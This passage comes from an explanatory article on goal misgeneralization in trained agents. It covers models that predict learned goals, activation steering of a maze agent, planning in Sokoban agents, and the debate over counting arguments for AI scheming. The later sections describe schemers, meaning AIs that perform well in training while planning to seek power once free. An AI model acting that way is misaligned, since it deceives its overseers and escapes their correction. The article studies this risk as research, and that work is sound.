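where $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object. The first term favours success. The second favours uncertainty, which keeps $p$ below 1, and $\tau$ sets how much it counts. The slope of $J$ with respect to the goal's value is $(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)$, so the changes stop when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. A complete stage therefore takes the weights to

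$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the shortfall, the amount by which the goal's current value is below $1/\tau$. Geometrically, training moves $w$ to the nearest point where the new goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, and leaves everything else unchanged.

For example, suppose $1/\tau$ is 4, all the weights start at 0, and the salience is 1 for red, 1 for black and 2 for cross. The agent first trains on red crosses, for which $S^T\phi$ is 1 for red and 2 for cross, with a squared length of $1^2+2^2=5$. The shortfall is 4, so the weight for red rises to $\tfrac45\times1=0.8$ and the weight for cross to $\tfrac45\times2=1.6$. Multiplying by salience again makes red worth 0.8 and cross worth 3.2. A feature with twice the salience gets four times the value, because salience affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that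 weight adds to the value.

Next, the agent trains on black crosses. A black cross is already worth 3.2 because of its shape, so the shortfall is only 0.8 and the changes are a fifth as large:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.8 | 0.16 | 3.84 | 4.64 | 4.0 |
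| Black cross only | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The value of red persists, and the value of black is a fifth of what it would have been without the first stage. When this agent chooses between a red cross and a black one, it picks the red one about 65 per cent of the time, even though it most recently earned its reward from black crosses.

If the second goal had been a black diamond, with a salience of 1 for diamond, the first stage would have inhibited nothing. Black and diamond would each be worth 2, and red and cross would keep their values of 0.8 and 3.2. A black cross would then be worth 5.2, more than either training goal. So this model implies that the object an agent values most can be one that never brought it reward.

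Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn from signals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. In the example, the value of cross blocks the value of black in the same way.

Brown and Young fitted their agents with a version that has a fuller table $S$, in which training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another, an effect they call feature confusion. For instance, training on diamonds raised the value of circles, while training on crosses lowered the value of rings. Each object was only 16 pixels wide, so a solid diamond and a solid circle may have looked similar to the network. Including $\tau$ and a shared starting weight, the model has 57 adjustable parameters,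 which are the same for every agent.

The fitted numbers also reproduce the case of the red diamonds and red crosses. If the weights start at 0, the formula predicts that shape accounts for 67 per cent of a red cross's value for an agent trained on red crosses alone, but only 25 per cent for an agent trained on red diamonds first. This isn't an independent test, because Brown and Young included both agents when they fitted the model.

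### How well the method predicts

To test their model, the researchers fitted the 57 numbers to some agents and predicted the choices of others. They compared it with several alternatives. An order-blind model treats all of an agent's goals as if it had trained on them at once, and another model uses only the last goal. A model without feature confusion has one salience for each feature, and a quadratic model also gives value to combinations of features. The table gives each model's average KL divergence, a measure of prediction error that is 0 for a perfect prediction.

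| Model | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Order-blind | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Quadratic | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No feature confusion | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last goal only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column is more impressive because the model predicted the effect of a second stage from agents that never had one. Its error was still about half that of the equal-probability guess. The researchers also fitted the model to agents trained without distractors and used it to predict those trained with them. The error was again only 0.153. In the model, a distractor's features lose value in training to the extent that they draw the agent away from its goal.

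When Brown and Young fitted the model to all 298 agents, it correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 87.71 per cent of pairs, excluding near-ties. The figure was 79.03 per cent when they considered only the relative choice between the two objects, ignoring how often the agent reached neither. These percentages aren't held-out results, but overfitting can't have contributed much, because the error for agents used in the fitting was 0.151, almost the same as for held-out agents.

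No model of this kind can get the error below 0.092, which is the error when each agent's values for the 24 objects are fitted directly to its own test choices. Latent policy gradients covers nearly 80 per cent of the distance from an equal-probability guess to that limit. If an object's value must be the sum of a colour value and a shape value, again fitted separately for each agent, the limit rises to 0.125. This increase suggests that an agent's attraction to red crosses isn't quite the sum of its attraction to red and its attraction to crosses.

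The results also partly address the earlier worry that "agents learn whatever is most salient" is circular. Brown and Young estimated the saliences from one group of agents and predicted the preferences of another. But they first had to observe agents choosing between these colours and shapes, so their method can't be used to predict in advance how salient a yellow star would be.

### Why ignoring the order cost so little

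The order-blind model did nearly as well as the full one. On held-out histories, the two models' errors differed by less than the standard error of either. With all agents included, the order-blind model predicted the preferred object in 87.10 per cent of pairs, compared with 87.71 per cent for the full model. Brown and Young conclude that order does affect preferences but explains a relatively small part of their variation, and that their model may not fully capture order effects.

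Part of the reason may be that the order of the goals could seldom matter in this experiment. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, 48 had two goals with no feature in common, and 8 trained on the same object twice. The other 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature, and swapping the goals made a difference for these agents.

Even those agents would make most test choices the same way whether the training goals came in sequence or together. In the worked example, suppose the agent chooses between a green cross and a red ring, and that green and ring are worth nothing. The cross is worth 3.04 more than the ring if the goals came in sequence and 3.11 more if they came together, so the agent nearly always goes to the cross. The order matters more when the choice is between a red cross and a black cross. Training on both at once would make each worth 4.0, so the agent would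 choose them equally often, whereas training on red crosses first makes it choose the red one about 65 per cent of the time.

For predicting an agent's preferences, which goals it has trained on matters much more than their order. The model that used only the last goal was clearly less accurate than the others, at 77.28 per cent. A complete but unordered list of past goals would be more useful than knowing exactly what the latest one was.

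### What the experiment leaves open

Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained one agent for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a different random seed can reverse an agent's preference, so any of the individual cases above might have had a different result with another seed. The averages over many agents are more reliable. Brown and Young point out that the large number of related histories partly makes up for training only one seed per history.

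Some of the error in the failed predictions may come from chance, which no theory of training could remove, and some from patterns that the predictive model misses. Training 20 agents on the same history would help separate the two. If those agents differed from each other about as much as they differed from the prediction, the model would already be close to as accurate as possible.

A more basic limit is that the experimenters chose the features. Their objects differed only in colour and shape, and the model can represent a goal only in terms of the ten colours and shapes on its list. The same method applied to CoinRun, with a list of the coin's colour, shape and size, could not have predicted "move right". The experiment is good evidence that learned goals are fairly predictable once the relevant features are known, but in a less controlled setting, finding those features may take most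 of the effort.

### Why shape won here and colour won before

Langosco and colleagues' agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape seemed to matter more. Earlier work on convolutional networks doesn't show which preference to expect. Brown and Young cite studies in which the networks classified objects by shape rather than colour, while Scimeca and colleagues found that colour dominated.

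The size of the objects is one likely cause. In the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a visible object took up one to four pixels, which leaves almost no shape to learn, while each of Brown and Young's objects had 16 by 16 pixels. But size can't be the whole explanation. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the yellow gem in small mazes where the shapes stayed visible, apparently because of the colour channel they relied on.

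The particular colours and shapes matter as well. Brown and Young's fitted model gives a strength for each feature, which measures how strongly training on the feature raises its own value:

| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Black | 1.59 |

Three of the four shapes are stronger than every colour, but the diamond is weaker than both blue and red. This fits the behaviour of the agent that trained on red diamonds and went for red. If all the goals had been red or blue diamonds, Brown and Young would probably have reported that colour outweighs shape.

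The two groups also used different convolutional networks, and Langosco and colleagues' mazes had varied background textures. Nobody has trained both networks on both sets of mazes, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from the mazes' appearance.

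## Whether the agent has one goal: evidence from inside a maze network

Brown and Young found that a list of scores could sum up most of an agent's choices. Consistent choices don't by themselves show that the agent has a goal, since a falling stone behaves consistently too. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask when a description in terms of goals is useful, and discuss examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, and Newton's laws predict that path more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

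The third example is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even when it chooses moves from the current board without searching through future ones. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a huge list of weights, whereas its goal of winning takes a few words to state. So a goal can be the best description of a system that doesn't search ahead.

### Goal or rule?

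Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation, which Langosco and colleagues later adapted to define goal misgeneralization. As a reminder, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of a path $\tau$ averaged over a list of possible goals, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over simple rules that react to what is directly ahead. If both kinds of explanation seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent is

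$$P(\mathrm{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)}$$

The calculation allows for errors under both explanations. An agent can take a wrong step, or a device can break its rule, with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. A detour is therefore evidence against a goal but does not rule it out.

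By Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the changed environment and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ on average over its paths. They tried this on four kinds of scripted path. In the table, a lower number in the two middle columns means a better explanation:

| Path | $-\ln p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ | $-\ln p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
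|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal has moved; shortest route to its old position (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves unless the path meets a memorized route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal has moved; shortest route to its new position (robust agent) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the table, the wrong goal gets the same 0.9999 as the right one. To find out which goal the agent has, an observer must compare the goals on the list:

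$$\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$$

Here $\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$ is the prior, or how plausible the goal $R$ seemed before anyone saw the path. Langosco and colleagues' list of possible goals contains only the squares of their grid, and a longer list would make each goal less plausible. If the list were about 8 million times as long and none of the added goals fit the path, a device would explain the misgeneralizing path as well as an agent would. That margin is large enough if every possible goal is a single square. But there are vastly more compound goals, such as "go to the cheese if it is near, otherwise go to the corner", and Langosco and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over goals.

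The result also depends on which goals the list leaves out. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, the only goals on the list were to reach one of four coloured balloons. The method classified an object that turned whenever it faced a wall as a device, because a simple rule explained its path very well. But "avoid walls" wasn't on the list, so no path could have been evidence for that goal.

Another of their paths headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. On the table's scale, where lower is better, this path scored 64.5 as the work of a device and 92.1 as the work of an agent with one fixed goal. When they allowed the agent's goal to change along the way, its score fell to 30.3, which made an agent a much better explanation than a device. An observer who assumes a single goal can therefore mistake an agent with two goals for a device with no goal. Langosco and colleagues did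 not allow for changes of goal in their version.

### One network, two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) focuses on an agent that seems to have two goals. It was one of 15 agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes, varying the size of the top-right region where the cheese could appear. The agents with the two smallest regions never went for cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares, much like the corner-maze agent described earlier. The agent with two apparent goals was trained with a 5 by 5 region. In new mazes with the cheese anywhere, it sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

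In training, the agent benefited from pursuing both the corner and the cheese. Heading for the corner brought it close to the cheese, but it then had to find the right square within that region.

To find out what decides between the two, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese splits off from the route to the corner, so the agent couldn't come across the cheese on the direct route to the corner. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in the region where it appeared during training. Although the agent is known for misgeneralizing its goal, it reached the cheese, its intended target, in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

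Mini and colleagues tested 11 measurements of each maze as predictors of the agent's choice. Six were useful, but they overlapped heavily, so the researchers kept the three whose effect had the same direction in each of 2,000 random splits of the data. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances increased.

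A logistic regression on the three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of mazes not used to fit it. Always predicting "cheese" is right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the distances eliminates nearly two fifths of that baseline's errors. The remaining errors may come from unmeasured features or from chance in the agent's moves.

The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising because the agent can't walk through walls. If it only wanted to reach the cheese quickly, only the number of steps would matter. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it. They are less confident about the effect of this distance than about that of the number of steps, and their results from other agents support that caution. When they fitted the same regression to 13 of the 15 agents, all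 13 were less likely to go for cheese that was more steps away or further from the corner, but only nine were less likely to go for cheese at a greater straight-line distance from the decision square.

### Finding the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then looked for these goals inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through the network, the activations (the numbers it computes from the current image) form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

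A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so Mini and colleagues tested for an effect by replacing the values in these 11 channels with values from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the position of the cheese, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze. Its behavior should therefore not change if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

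Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from another maze changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place there, and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place. We shouldn't expect the first figure to be close to 100 per cent, because the same turn may be right for both positions of the cheese, or the agent may head for the corner in either case. The second figure suggests that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position.

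A second measurement gave weaker support. The researchers averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. When the cheese-tracking channels were given values from a maze with the cheese in a random place, the average change was 1.26 per cent. With values from a maze with the cheese in the same place, it was 0.88 per cent. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The cheese-tracking channels clearly have more influence than most, but about 70 per cent of their effect remained when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels only tracked the cheese.

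### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent by editing its activations. They set one of the 32,768 numbers at one stage of the network to a high value, choosing a number in a channel that tracks the cheese. The agent often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that number and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they took the cheese out of the maze and calculated how likely the agent was to walk directly to each target square:

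$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of taking each of the $t$ correct steps, which makes long and short routes comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. Real cheese on the target square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits worked worst for targets far from the route to the corner.

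These edits probably changed the network's information about where the cheese was without changing the agent's attraction to cheese. Cheese-tracking channels alone don't show that cheese is a goal, because an agent that avoided cheese would also need to track its position. The agent's movement towards the edited position is better evidence.

The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by recording the network's activations in a maze with the cheese and subtracting those in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares. In many mazes, the effect was the same as removing the cheese from the image. Adding the vector made no difference.

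They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version in which the open squares reached further into the top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared. This suggests that the network's responses to the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate. The evidence for the corner is less complete, because Mini and colleagues identified specific channels only for the cheese.

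### Two goals or a bundle of habits?

This agent learned both the intended goal of going to the cheese and the proxy of going to the corner, and the layout of the maze affects which it pursues. During training, the cheese was always near the corner, so the two goals rarely conflicted. Training therefore didn't push the agent to drop either one, and did little to determine which it would follow when the cheese and the corner are far apart. If Orseau and colleagues' calculation were applied to one maze at a time, most of the agent's paths would probably count as goal-directed, but the inferred goal would be the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

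A sceptic might say that the maze agent has no goals, only habits, such as turning towards cheese when it is close and otherwise heading up and to the right. Some of the evidence fits this view. The straight-line distance to the cheese seems to affect the agent's choice, although it is of little use to an agent that has to walk around walls. In some mazes the agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. A long enough list of context-specific goals can also fit any behaviour, so the word "goal" could become meaningless.

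The main weakness of this objection is that simple habits wouldn't get the agent through unfamiliar mazes, whether it is heading for the corner or the cheese. A complete set of habits would have to specify the right turn for every arrangement of walls. "Goes to the cheese" is a far shorter description, as "plays to win" is for AlphaGo's policy network. The effect of the edits is also hard to explain if the agent has separate habits for separate situations, because changing one number altered a whole series of turns so that they led to a new place.

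This reply justifies calling the cheese a goal, but it doesn't show that the agent plans a route or compares the results of different moves. Mini and colleagues looked for signs of the agent's targets rather than its plans. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without a learned optimization process, and that their experiments don't demonstrate one.

### Evidence of planning in other agents

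Researchers have found plans inside agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that was given no explicit model for predicting what its moves would do. Its network has memory and does several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

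The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's future moves from the network's activations. For each square, one classifier predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These classifiers were much more accurate than similar ones given only the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the predictions improved during the wait, as we would expect if the network was refining a plan.

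Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans by editing its activations. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route and normally took the short one. Their edits marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 to 33.7 per cent for random edits of similar size. Edits to the route of a box succeeded less often, in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of cases.

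In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of the same type builds its plans. The network stores possible paths in particular channels and extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Paths that run into obstacles shrink back, and the strongest of several competing paths suppresses the others. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for 37 other channels.

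They also found a small mismatch between these plans and the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in Sokoban, so an agent that rated paths by reward would rate longer ones lower, but this network's path channels don't encode length. The agent tends to take the shorter path because that path is usually the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Taufeeque and colleagues call the mismatch benign and present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

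These results refute the general claim that agents trained without a model of their environment can only acquire habits. They don't show that the maze agent plans, since its network has no memory. But Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a residual network, which is closer to the maze agent's design.

### Did the agent prefer the corner or miss the cheese?

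*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. It argues that behaviour isn't enough, partly because an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. In the experiments, a language model moved through a grid presented as text. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. It is hard to tell from the moves alone whether keys attracted the model or it had mistakenly concluded that it needed one.

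Arghal and colleagues therefore also decoded the model's internal map of the grid and compared its moves with that map. The map was coarse and showed the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with it, so a move that looks wrong can make sense if the map is mistaken.

The same comparison would be useful for the maze agent. Subtracting the cheese vector often makes it go to the corner, apparently because the network no longer detects the cheese. Some of its trips to the corner without this intervention could have the same cause, in which case the agent isn't choosing the corner over the cheese in those mazes. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the cheese-tracking channels are weaker in the mazes where the agent goes to the corner.

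## Whether the results support a vast space of arbitrary goals

Some writers on AI risk make a far larger claim than that a maze agent may head for the wrong corner. They argue that training draws a system's goal from a vast space of possible goals, and that the result will probably have little to do with what the designers wanted. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online post, gives the general pattern of the reasoning: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to learned goals, the argument has three premises:

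1. Very many goals fit any training record.
2. Nothing in training favours the intended goal among them.
3. Most of the other goals are far from the intended one.

If all three are true, the learned goal will probably be far from the intended one.

### What the main sources claim

The best-known sources for this argument each claim something narrower. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) write about mesa-optimizers, which pursue a goal through their own internal reasoning. If the training environment can't distinguish between many objectives, a mesa-optimizer can do well in training with any of them, so they conclude that most mesa-optimizers that do well will have a wrong goal. They don't say that most of the wrong goals are far from the right one, and most of their examples are proxies for it. One exception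 is a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and cleans only because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) instead counts the goals that could lead an AI to do well in training. A schemer, in his sense, is an AI that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any long-run goal, such as making paperclips or staples, could give an AI a reason to do this. Other systems that earn high reward need fairly specific goals, so by this count there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers.

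Carlsmith puts goal misgeneralization on the narrow side of this comparison and cites the experiments of Langosco, Shah and their colleagues as examples. An agent rewarded for collecting gold coins might learn to collect anything gold, but whatever it learns to pursue must correlate very closely with getting gold coins. On his account, then, a CoinRun agent that runs right has one of a restricted set of goals, so his count of possible goals does not support the idea that misgeneralized goals come from a vast space.

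Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to the full argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and on its website. On the website, they address why an AI would pursue anything other than its training target by imagining one trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and would most likely end up with a collection of preferences. All of these preferences produce a red barn in training, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can tell what they would produce in a much smarter AI.

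But they don't assume that every goal is equally likely. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the site, they write that training tends to take whatever mechanism most easily produces more useful behaviour. This claimed bias agrees with much of the evidence from small networks.

### Many goals do fit

Compound goals, which match the intended goal on the training levels and a different goal elsewhere, are enough to show that the first premise is true.

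An agent can keep a goal even when the training record contains evidence against it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent is rewarded for the light. The reward arrives with the light, so its timing in the record is evidence that the button press is not what is being rewarded. But an agent that wants to press the button behaves exactly like one that wants the lamp on, and because training selects agents by their behaviour, it can't distinguish between them.

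The number of goals that fit an agent's training record also depends on how much the agent understands. A system that aims to make everything black, and understands that it is in training, can give the right answers until it is free to act. If a system can do this, almost any long-term goal fits its training record. One participant in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), makes this point and adds that such scheming is far beyond CoinRun agents. A CoinRun agent that tried to make everything black would never have reached the coin, and training would have removed the habit. The toy experiments therefore provide evidence only about goals that earn reward when an agent pursues them directly, and they can't confirm or refute Carlsmith's count of schemers.

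### Why the number of goals is not enough

Belrose and Pope dispute the inference that a type of goal is more likely to be learned because there are more goals of that type. They parody it by applying the same reasoning to memorization. A network must compute a fairly specific function to be right about new data, but one that only memorizes its training data can output anything on the rest. There are more networks that memorize, so by this reasoning we would wrongly expect training to produce one.

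Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 problems. The number of functions that fit the training set perfectly is therefore

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

which has more than 430 million digits. Practically all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong. Networks trained on the task nevertheless do well on sums that they haven't seen.

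Networks can also learn solutions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and others rewarded classifiers for doing badly on held-out data. These classifiers were almost perfect on the training set and close to chance on new examples, while ordinary training on the same data produced a network that was right 98.5 per cent of the time. The two kinds of solution were close together in weight space, but ordinary training found the one that generalized well.

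Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possible outcomes equal probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Counting the six faces of a die gives each a probability of one sixth, but counting every orientation in which the die could come to rest would lead us to expect it to end up balanced on an edge or a corner most of the time.

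The parody works against an argument that only counts goals, but it doesn't show that training finds the intended one. The new sums are the same kind as the training sums. CoinRun agents passed the equivalent test on new levels with the coin at the right-hand end, but this didn't show whether they had learned to go to the coin or to move right.

### Weighing the goals

Several participants in the discussion of the essay reply that nobody has to count goals equally. We can give each goal $g$ that fits the training record a weight $w(g)$ for how strongly training favours it. The probability of learning the intended goal $g^*$ is then

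$$P(g^*)=\frac{w(g^*)}{\sum_g w(g)}$$

Suppose a million other goals also fit the training data. If all the goals have equal weight, the intended goal has about a one-in-a-million chance of being learned. If each of the others has only a hundred-millionth of the intended goal's weight, their combined weight is a hundredth of the intended goal's, and the intended goal's chance is 99 per cent. Adding one proxy with nine times the intended goal's weight lowers that chance to about 10 per cent, and the million low-weight goals make almost no difference.

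Misgeneralization in CoinRun looks much more like the case with one strong competitor. Agents with different random seeds all learned to move right, whereas a draw from a million roughly equal goals would have given a different one nearly every time. Moving the coin on a few training levels also made the agents go for it much more often on levels they had never played. If many odd goals had been responsible, penalizing "move right" would have led the agents to learn another of them, such as "go to the coin on these 2,000 levels and move right on the others".

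One participant in the discussion uses this result against counting arguments, saying that randomizing the coin's position in a couple of per cent of levels fixed the problem. That overstates the result, since Langosco and colleagues found that more randomization helped further. Still, astronomically many strange rules fit the randomized levels, and the agents mostly didn't learn one that showed up in their test behavior.

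Another participant answers that, under any reasonable weighting, the unwanted generalizations still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. This may be true of a complex goal such as acting on human values, and the CoinRun result can't rule it out. But nobody in the exchange supplies the weights, and without them the answer is a conjecture about the learner's inductive bias that no longer depends much on how many unwanted generalizations there are.

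### How much selection can training apply?

Carlsmith thinks counting arguments often neglect the power of selection. Engineers build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one. He imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each training step at least halves the remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have many more.

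The calculation assumes that each training step selects against the unwanted goals. In the original CoinRun experiment, 200 million steps did not separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level, because both always earned the same reward. Longer training selects against a wrong goal only if some levels reward it less than the intended goal, so strong selection is a reason for optimism only where designers can provide such levels.

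For this reason, and because training may treat whole classes of system differently, Carlsmith gives little weight to a strict count. He compares the problem to guessing where someone called Bob will eat. Even if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may prefer Mexican food, so we can't conclude that he will choose a Chinese restaurant. Carlsmith is more persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument, on which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He estimates a probability of scheming of about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems that are somewhat above human level and understand their own situation.

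Belrose and Pope reply that the hazy version can be parodied with an equally hazy argument about memorization, and they put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The experiments with toy agents can't settle a disagreement about scheming, but they do suggest the kind of explanation the hazy argument calls for, which is a measured bias or a loss of reward, such as the reward an agent loses by following "move right" when coins are placed randomly.

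### Does simplicity bring the vast space back?

A defender of the argument can accept that learners prefer simple goals and add this preference as a premise. Hubinger and colleagues point out that wrong objectives outnumber right ones, so a learner that looks for a simple objective has more wrong ones to choose from. They expect that several of these will usually be simpler than any correct one. On this view, the vast space of goals matters because it is likely to contain a very simple wrong one.

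Taken literally, the argument from simplicity implies that a system trained only on gold coins could learn to maximize hydrogen, if hydrogen happened to be the simplest possible target. Carlsmith, who gives this example, doubts that training would produce goals unrelated to what mattered in training just because they are simple. The toy agents support his doubt. Training doesn't reinforce the pursuit of a feature that never helps to earn reward, however simple the feature is, and the agents' goals nearly always involved something that training had connected with reward: a direction, a corner, keys, a partner's route, or the colour and shape of an object.

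Training in these experiments therefore strongly favoured some of the goals that fit over others. This contradicts the second premise if the premise means that training favours none of them. But training didn't favour the intended goal because it was intended. A CoinRun agent had no information that its designers cared about the coin more than the wall, and the yellow-line agents had none about whether their designers meant them to follow colour or shape. When agents did learn the intended goal, it was because that goal was easier to learn than the remaining alternatives or because the alternatives earned less reward.

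### Near in content, far in outcome

According to the third premise, most of the other goals are far from the intended one. This may well be true of all the goals that fit the training record, because nothing limits what a compound goal specifies outside the training levels. But the argument requires it to be true of the goals that agents are likely to learn, and the toy evidence is against that, because every proxy that researchers identified in the main experiments was closely correlated with reward.

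Hubinger and colleagues explain how a wrong goal can be close to the intended one, using two cleaning robots as examples. One robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors, and it earns its reward because sweeping cleans the floor as a side effect. Another robot's goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans the floor to get it. In both cases, a causal link in the training environment connects the robot's goal to the designers' goal. Most of the proxies in the toy experiments resemble sweeping, because moving right or going to the corner brought the agent to the reward whether or not it was pursuing the rewarded object.

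An agent trained on red lines chose blue lines over green ones. This was the preference least related to training in the experiments, and even this agent was still pursuing lines.

A goal close in content to the intended one can lead to a very bad outcome once the causal link between them breaks. The sweeping robot will scatter the dust back onto the floor if it can, because it can then sweep again. The other robot may vacuum up the soil from a potted plant. Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

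Most of the toy games limit how badly an agent can score. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin scores zero, the same as one that stands still. The Cultural Transmission agent could lose points, and it did far worse than an agent that moved at random when its partner led it to the wrong spheres. Yet its learned goal, to follow a partner who had almost always been right, was still very close to the intended one.

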